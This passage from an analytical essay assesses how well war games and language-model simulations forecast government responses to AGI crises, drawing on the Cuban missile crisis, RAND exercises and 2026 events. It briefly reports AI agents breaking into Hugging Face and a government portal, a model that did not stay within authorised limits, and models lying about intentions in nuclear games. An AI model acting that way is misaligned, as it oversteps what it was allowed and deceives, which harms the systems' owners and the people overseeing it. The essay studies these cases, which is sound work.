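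Lawyers are easy to leave out of a game because they seldom decide whether a country acts, but in October 1962 they affected when and how the United States acted. The Justice Department's Nicholas Katzenbach thought self-defence was enough to justify using force. Leonard Meeker of the State Department apparently suggested also getting approval from the Organization of American States, the regional body. Acheson refused to accept that as a condition. The 20 October plan still left 24 hours between Kennedy's television speech and the start of the blockade so that diplomats could seek that approval. The government also called the blockade a "quarantine" to avoid the legal difficulties of the usual word.

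Allies influenced Kennedy before he consulted them. He told the Joint Chiefs that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviet Union an opening to take Berlin, and that NATO's members would then blame the Americans for losing it. British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan sent his first reaction only after Kennedy had settled on the blockade. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 507th Meeting of the National Security Council*, Kennedy thought the message contained the best argument for doing nothing. He still announced the blockade a few hours later.

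Congress came even later. JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* show that on the morning after the speech, ExCom discussed how to brief members of Congress and the press on the reasons for a decision already taken. So for a quick military move, leaving senators out of a game may make very little difference, and a game without allies only needs players who can imagine how allies will react.

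The omission would matter a great deal for other moves. A president can order a cyberattack with the help of a few agencies. If he offers a rival access to American laboratories in exchange for access to theirs, he needs the companies to cooperate, lawyers to find the legal authority to compel them, and probably Congress to pay for inspectors. The exercise's omissions therefore made the invented group's offer look easier to carry out, but barely affected the cyberattack it held in reserve.

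### A president who departs from the advice

On 23 October, ExCom recommended that if a U-2 was shot down, the United States should bomb the missile site responsible, and Kennedy approved. Four days later, a Soviet missile destroyed a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, but Kennedy did not order the strike. ExCom had considered this exact situation and still wrongly predicted what the president would do.

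That evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, provided that Moscow kept the arrangement secret. Several members of ExCom, including the vice-president, did not know about it. Allison's reconstruction, written six years later from the sources then available, gives reasons why the United States would not trade missiles during a crisis. Even a perfect simulation of ExCom's discussions could have missed this part of the settlement, because most of the group was not present when it was arranged.

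Designers could add a player who acts as president, hears the group's advice and then decides alone. This would show how often such a player goes against the advice. It would be less useful for predicting what a particular president would do, because that president's temperament and private contacts with the other side may matter more than the requirements of the office.

### After the order

Allison writes that there is a considerable gap between what leaders choose and what organisations implement. After a war warning on 27 November 1941, General Douglas MacArthur ordered the heavy bombers in the Philippines to move to a safer airfield. The army kept reinforcing the islands, as it knew how to do, and not all the bombers had moved when the Japanese attacked. A player who gave the same order in a game would have assumed that the aircraft were safe.

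In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, RAND's players doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the robots, vehicles and control systems that the rogue agents might use. They pointed out that a shutdown would need the cooperation of the companies that built and ran the machines, and that some of those companies were foreign. These are useful warnings about what to prepare. But nobody in the exercise has to shut anything down, so a group can ignore the difficulty without consequence.

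Allison concludes from cases like MacArthur's that the best guide to what an organisation will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Analysts can use this rule to make a forecast and compare it with the result of any game. Before asking what twelve players would order, they could ask which agencies have staff and a rehearsed plan for the problem, and expect the government to do something close to that plan.

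### What governments did in 2026

Until recently, analysts had no real events to compare with an AGI exercise. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* puts the number of agents at nearly 700 and adds that Australia later blamed an OpenAI agent for breaching a government health data portal. These incidents were not AGI crises and did not set one state against another. They still allow a rough check on the Robot Insurgency exercise, where players in every run asked for the ability to attribute an AI attack quickly and for a channel to Beijing set up in advance.

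According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attribution came from OpenAI itself, which concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out. RAND's players had mostly wanted the government to be able to identify the source of such an attack, alone or in partnership with the laboratories. The incident was closer to the exercises that Shamir and colleagues ran in Europe, in which officials depended on what the developer chose to share.

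American officials then asked for more. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Democrats sent their own questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, but that inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident (Axios, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*, 2026), so it can't simply count as a response. At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally unenforceable accord on internal controls and outside auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press,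 2026) reports his description of it.

The channel to Beijing is the better match. On 25 September, about ten weeks after the attack, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Making the channel work is harder than agreeing on it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for warning each other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

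That month Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. In a war game, the facilitator would have recorded an agreement and moved to the next turn. Officials who had to apply the real one would have only Bessent's description to work from.

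### How much credit the exercise deserves

RAND reported in 2025, before any of this happened, that its players wanted a channel. That counts in the exercise's favour, and the finding has held up well as a claim about what could happen. Anyone who read the report had good reason to work out in advance how such a channel might operate.

The resemblance between the channel the players wanted and what the American and Chinese governments later announced is poor evidence of an ability to forecast, mainly because the comparison was chosen after the event. RAND's published lists contain 19 main items. If each had an independent 10% chance of resembling something that governments did over the next 18 months, there would be about an 86% chance of at least one match. A channel was also an easy guess, since Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline eight months after the missile crisis. American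 and Chinese officials were already discussing trade and AI before the September summit, so they might have announced something similar without the incidents. The players also said only that they would want a channel, without predicting that anyone would build one.

Allison's organisational model explains this better, though it too benefits from hindsight. Governments mostly responded by doing what they already knew how to do. Senators wrote to a company, and a summit produced a dialogue. Bessent, the treasury secretary, became the main American voice on the AI channel because he already led on relations with China. A game designer writing role cards would more likely have given that job to the secretary of state.

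A related dispute about AI chips showed agencies bargaining with each other. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting China's access to the chips, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce the week before. On 3 December senators of both parties voted to subpoena the commerce secretary if he failed to attend a hearing on the 17th, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. The dispute was about smuggled chips, not the rogue agents, but it suggests that a game can mislead when one player acts for all of Commerce without interference from other agencies or Congress.

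Trump's position would have been hard for any player to reproduce. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In November he opposed any global regulation that might "stifle" it but, according to Mint, also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. If a player made all three statements in one afternoon, the facilitator would probably ask for an explanation.

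### A company that waited

In Intelligence Rising, no team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI delayed it over safety, but in 2026 OpenAI did. It paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped other work on its most capable models after further incidents. It also shelved the planned October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, as Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

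OpenAI's delay is enough to refute the claim that the games show companies never wait. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a company on the verge of a decisive advantage would press ahead, because OpenAI was holding back the next version of a product it already sold, while the teams in the game were about to deploy AI that could settle the contest. OpenAI had also begun releasing the previous version in early September, despite having rated that model's cyber abilities as critical.

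A real company has reasons to wait that a team in a game lacks. It will still have customers next month, and in OpenAI's case senators were already demanding answers. But part of the difference may come from how much time each turn covers. A turn in Intelligence Rising represents two years, so a pause of a few weeks or even several months would fit inside one turn, and every team could have paused as OpenAI did without the facilitators noticing.

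## Can repeated experiments or language-model players fix these weaknesses?

Forty-three games is a lot by the standards of war gaming, and in none of the Intelligence Rising sessions did a team about to deploy the most advanced AI hold it back over safety. To see how much that tells us, suppose that in games of this kind a team delays with probability *r*, and that the games are independent. The chance of seeing no delay in 43 games is (1 − *r*)^43, which falls to 5% when

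*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.07.

If the true rate were above 7%, more than 95% of such series of games would include at least one team that delayed. So 7% is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

This bound is too low, partly because not every game reached the choice. If we counted only the 17 games for which the facilitators completed a record form, the bound would be 16%. The games were also not independent. Suppose each of the three facilitators ran about a third of them, and results under the same facilitator have a correlation of 0.3, though nobody has measured this correlation. The usual correction divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*k*, where *m* is the number of games per facilitator and *k* is the correlation. Here the divisor is about 5, so the 43 games give about as much information as 9 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 29%.

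All 43 games also came from the same designers. If that gave the results of every pair of games a correlation of 0.3, the 43 games would provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Running more of them would hardly help, because even an infinite number would provide only as much information as 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent games. To learn more, researchers would need other facilitators and other games.

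These bounds apply only to similar games with similar players, not to how often real companies delay. OpenAI did delay in 2026.

### SIGNAL

Researchers have tried to supply the missing runs with experimental war games. Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju (2021) explain in *Experiences with SIGNAL* that smaller effects take more games to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two versions of a game, researchers need about 24 groups per version if 30% of groups strike in one version and 70% in the other. They need about 97 per version if the rates are 40% and 60%, and about 390 if they are 45% and 55%. A think tank could manage 24 groups per version, but 390 is realistic only online.

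Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions built SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands), an online game with a board-game version. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. Three players each lead an invented country, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In each of five rounds, players first place tokens on the map to show where they might act and lay down cards whose backs reveal only whether the planned action is nuclear, conventional or economic. Then they take turns playing the cards. They score points for infrastructure, resources and keeping their own territory.

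The researchers wanted to know whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as precise low-yield ones, make nuclear use more likely. Both nuclear players always had ordinary nuclear weapons, and in some games they had tailored ones too. Fixed rules, rather than a facilitator's judgment, decided the result of every move, which let the team collect 479 usable games by the end of 2019, 447 of them online. The 2022 paper is about the method and doesn't report whether the tailored weapons made a difference.

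It does show what designers give up to get clean comparisons. In early tests, players changed their behavior when an invented country even superficially resembled a real one, so the designers redrew the map and avoided the color red. This makes sense for a study of weapons in general, but anyone who wants to know what Washington or Beijing would do needs players to think about those governments, including their preconceptions about them.

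The designers also built in no penalty for using nuclear weapons, because it would have biased the behavior they were studying. A nuclear attack cost about as much as other military actions, and players made considerable use of ordinary nuclear weapons. Senior officials in Cold War games almost never used nuclear weapons. But a nuclear weapon in SIGNAL only removes a few hexagons from a map, so its players' readiness to use one is poor evidence about people who imagine a city being destroyed.

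Recruiting was difficult too. Thousands of people played SIGNAL, but visitors to the website often couldn't find two opponents, so team members took turns on "play duty". About a third of the players were unpaid members of the public. Paid players included workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Some players ignored the goals and either tried to arrange a peaceful three-way tie, which the scoring made impossible, or fired nuclear weapons at random.

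### A cyber weapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports an experiment closer to an AGI exercise, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of an invented country. In one scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbor of equal strength had stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the region. In a second, the neighbor invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

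The researchers randomly gave teams one of four briefings. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons. Others had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbor had such a weapon against them. The remaining teams had both or neither.

| Briefing | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
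|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The vulnerable teams did not strike early, even though many scholars had warned that a vulnerable country would do so before it lost the ability to strike at all. Some players said they were more careful because they doubted their own weapons would work. The danger came from the teams with the exploit, which often combined it with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbor's nuclear forces.

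The result for nuclear use is unlikely to be luck. About nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If half of all teams had the exploit and it made no difference, all the teams that used nuclear weapons would have it less than once in 500 times. The result for alerts is much weaker. The gap between the two briefings with an exploit, taken together, and the two without is about 12 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five.

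No series of one-off discussions could have established this. The finding also suggests testing in an AGI game whether a cabinet that thinks it can switch off a rival's data centres becomes bolder in other ways. The players in the invented Washington session kept a cyberattack in reserve, and nobody asked how that affected the rest of their advice.

The experiment also shows how hard it is to control what players believe. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their second plan anyway. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair the weakness, although the briefing said it was unclear how to do so. In the worked strike example, these players would use their own value of *s*, the chance that an attack succeeds, rather than the one the organizers gave them.

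To make the teams comparable, Schneider and colleagues gave them no live opponent and no rulings. Each team made one move per scenario, and its first plan had no effect on the second scenario. This removed the interaction that Armstrong credits for the accuracy of role-play. The researchers had also worried about losing this interaction, but were reassured that many teams wrote conditional plans, such as "if they do this, we will do that". They also made the exploit more powerful than they thought likely in reality, so a real one might have a smaller effect. Only 27% of the players had government experience.

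The game did hold players' attention. In an online version, 97.5% of players correctly answered questions about the scenario, compared with 73% of people who took a survey based on the same scenario.

### Many players or the right players?

In *Next-generation wargames*, published in *Science* in 2018, Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues proposed using online games and experimental methods to build large datasets of human decisions that other researchers could replicate. Oberholtzer, Doll and three colleagues, including David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, replied in the same journal in 2019. In *Applying wargames to real-world policies*, they objected that a statistically significant result from unrepresentative players may be irrelevant to policy.

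Suppose, as an invented example, that real cabinets would order a strike 20% of the time and members of the public playing a cabinet would do so 50% of the time. A thousand games with the public would produce an estimate very close to 50%, which is 30 points too high. Ten games with real cabinet members would typically miss the true figure by about 13 points, so they would be better for forecasting.

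Now suppose researchers want to know how much a fast-takeoff briefing raises the chance of a strike, and the true increase is 20 percentage points for both cabinet members and the public, so the groups' different starting levels cancel out. An estimate from ten games with cabinet members, five with the briefing and five without, would typically be off by more than 25 points, while an estimate from a thousand games with the public would be off by about 3. Reddie's side therefore has the better argument for claims about comparisons, but only if the two groups respond alike, which the research on elites and the public only partly supports.

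The SIGNAL team later conceded much of the critics' point. Letchford and colleagues describe their game as a complement to traditional ones and say it doesn't offer contact with professional policymakers. They also collected data on players' expertise so that researchers could test whether experts play differently. This response is sensible but can't settle the matter, because even if play changed steadily from novices to experienced analysts, researchers would have to guess whether the trend continues up to the cabinet. It may not, since the principals in the 2016 White House game chose differently from their own deputies.

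### Language models as players

Human players are expensive and hard to recruit, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might be able to replace them. These models learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of human writing. They can read a briefing, argue in character and choose a move, and they can play hundreds of games with no memory of earlier ones.

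The first well-known experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, in some cases to nuclear weapons, with no predictable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their paper's statement that the models' responses "can be more aggressive and significantly affected by changes in the scenario".

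In the most detailed recent experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose its actual one. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. They could also make concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, but none ever did.

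GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without an explicit deadline and lost all four of those games against other models, but it used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and won six of eight. Two games ended exactly at the deadline with a nuclear strike. This resembles the rush of broken agreements at the end of human games. Payne notes, however, that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story.

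In Schneider's game, by contrast, only 9% of the human teams used nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. The two games aren't directly comparable, because her teams made a single move per scenario, while Payne's models could play for up to 40 turns and had to win. Still, anyone who had treated the models as stand-ins for people would have expected far more nuclear use than she found.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, reject using models as stand-ins for human players. They argue that a war game is a way to study human judgment, so a game between models produces data about models. Reddie had been one of the main advocates of large datasets, so his objection isn't to running many games. He and Panda suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve, governments publicly exaggerate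 their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and officials' private doubts seldom reach the data. They admit that this explanation is uncertain.

Payne also thinks that simulations with models are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. The models learned from human writing, so they could in principle have picked up human decision-making habits. Researchers can test whether they did by having people and models play the same game.

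### Comparisons with human players

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, made such a comparison using four simulations that graduate students in the United States had played, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. They gave six models the same reading material and lists of actions. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, which only three of the simulations had, they matched 16% to 33% of the time.

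Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time. The best models did clearly better than chance in the first round, but by the second the models did no better than chance. To judge these figures, we would also need to know how often two groups of students agree when they play the same country, since that rate might be low too.

The results are discouraging for AGI exercises in particular. The models agreed with the students most in the wildfire simulation, where everyone was dealing with a disaster, and least in the Arctic one, where the players were rivals. A race to AGI is more like the Arctic simulation. The models also diverged further from the students in later rounds, which is when a game is supposed to produce something that an expert couldn't have guessed.

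The models in this study mostly justified their moves by appealing to stability and cooperation, and reasoned little about adversaries. Payne's models, some of them earlier or smaller members of the same families, lied about their intentions and threatened each other with annihilation. Either the versions differ greatly or, more likely, the set-up strongly affects how a model plays. Even the language of the prompt may matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* notes that all of Payne's games were in English, and tests whether prompts in other languages can make models more restrained.

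Governments' actual decisions would be a better standard than students' choices. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the moves of eight models in a dispute over Greenland with those of states in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. However, a model's training data may include accounts of the historical cases. Green excluded people who recognised his disguised conflicts, but a model trained on thousands of books about the Cuban missile crisis would probably recognise it in any disguise. The fairest test would use decisions that governments made after the model's training ended.

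Language models also don't solve the problem of sample size. Running a thousand games with one model is like running a thousand games with the same twelve people. If the results have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, they give about as much information as three independent games, and the same limit would apply to more sessions of Intelligence Rising. Adding other models helps less than it seems, because they were trained on much of the same text.

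Panda and Reddie think models are better used to help run games for human players. A model can draft scenario documents, look for contradictions in them, prepare answers to questions players might ask, and search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns. Designers could also have models play a new AGI game a few hundred times before any official sees it, to find loopholes in the rules.

A language model may be a better player than a person in the role of the AI systems, which somebody has to play in the AI Futures games. Today's models are not the systems of an AGI crisis, but their behavior in a game is at least evidence about how machines act, whereas a human player can only imagine being one. If models play this role, two groups facing different models might have very different crises, so designers would have to vary the model deliberately.

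### A design for an AGI game

To test whether expecting a fast takeoff makes an American cabinet more likely to attack a rival's AI project, a research group could run 48 sessions of the invented Washington game. Runaway improvement would be four months away in 24 sessions and four years away in the other 24. That is enough sessions to detect a difference between attack rates of 30% and 70%. Each session would have live American and Chinese teams, so the study would need about 500 players, fewer than Schneider's study had.

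Players would estimate the chance of a decisive advantage before and after the briefing. The organizers would pair American teams with similar first estimates and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair gets which briefing. If the estimates didn't diverge after the briefings, a null result would show only that the briefings had failed to change players' minds.

The organizers could vary a second belief without adding sessions. Within each set of 24, the technical expert would tell half the teams that a cyberattack would probably work, and the other half that it would probably fail. All 48 sessions would still count towards both comparisons. With 12 sessions for each combination, though, the organizers could detect an interaction between the two beliefs only if it was very large.

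Six facilitators would each run eight sessions, four with each takeoff briefing. If one of them tended to encourage attacks, she would do so under both briefings, and the effect would largely cancel out of the comparison. Other people in a separate room would decide the results of moves from the teams' written orders. They wouldn't see the briefings, so they couldn't favor the answer they expected.

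SIGNAL's designers considered a random ending but chose a fixed number of rounds because the board game had to fit into events of a set length. They accepted that players would probably act differently if they knew which round was the last. The AGI group could instead book everyone for four hours, have a computer stop the game at a random moment in the last two, and use any remaining time for the debriefing. This would weaken the last-turn effect but not remove it, because players would still know that the game can't run past the fourth hour.

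Before the first session, the group would deposit a dated plan with a public registry. The plan would include the main outcome (whether the American team orders an attack), the number of sessions, and the rules for excluding sessions from the analysis. The SIGNAL team reasonably excluded games that ended before the third round, but researchers who choose such a rule after seeing the data can choose one that favors the result they want.

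The plan would also have the researchers, a panel of AI policy specialists and several language models each predict what share of teams will attack under each briefing. The game will have added little to what a questionnaire could have provided if the specialists are right, but if they are wrong in the same direction, the players have found something that experts miss.

Finally, the group would publish everything, including abandoned sessions, every ruling with its reasons, and anonymous data on the players. Schneider and colleagues put their replication files online. Publication is needed because, according to the Hoover Institution, organizations have changed a game's rules to influence its outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. But full publication might discourage serving officials from taking part. Schneider's team used invented countries partly so that officials wouldn't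 worry about revealing secrets, and a game about Washington and Beijing would lack that protection.

### What the design would leave unsolved

Most of the 500 players would not be officials. The group could reserve eight of the 48 sessions for people who have held senior posts, with four sessions under each takeoff briefing. This would be a useful but weak check, because those eight sessions alone would give a statistically significant result only if all four teams with one briefing attacked and none of the others did. The Chinese teams would be a bigger problem, because more sessions with Western specialists would only measure more precisely how those specialists think Beijing would act.

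The players would still have nothing real to lose. Random assignment corrects for this only if the lack of stakes raises the number of attacks by the same amount under both briefings, and it may not. A player who reads that the rival is four months from runaway AI might order an attack in a game, while an official with the same briefing might be too frightened of retaliation to do so. Even the comparison between briefings would then be wrong, and running more sessions would not reveal the error.

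The experiment would also end with an order, so it couldn't show whether a president would take the advice or whether the agencies could carry out the order. The people deciding the results of moves would have to guess how an AI system that doesn't exist yet would respond to an attack. Keeping these guesses consistent would make the 48 sessions comparable, but any wrong guess would then affect all of them.
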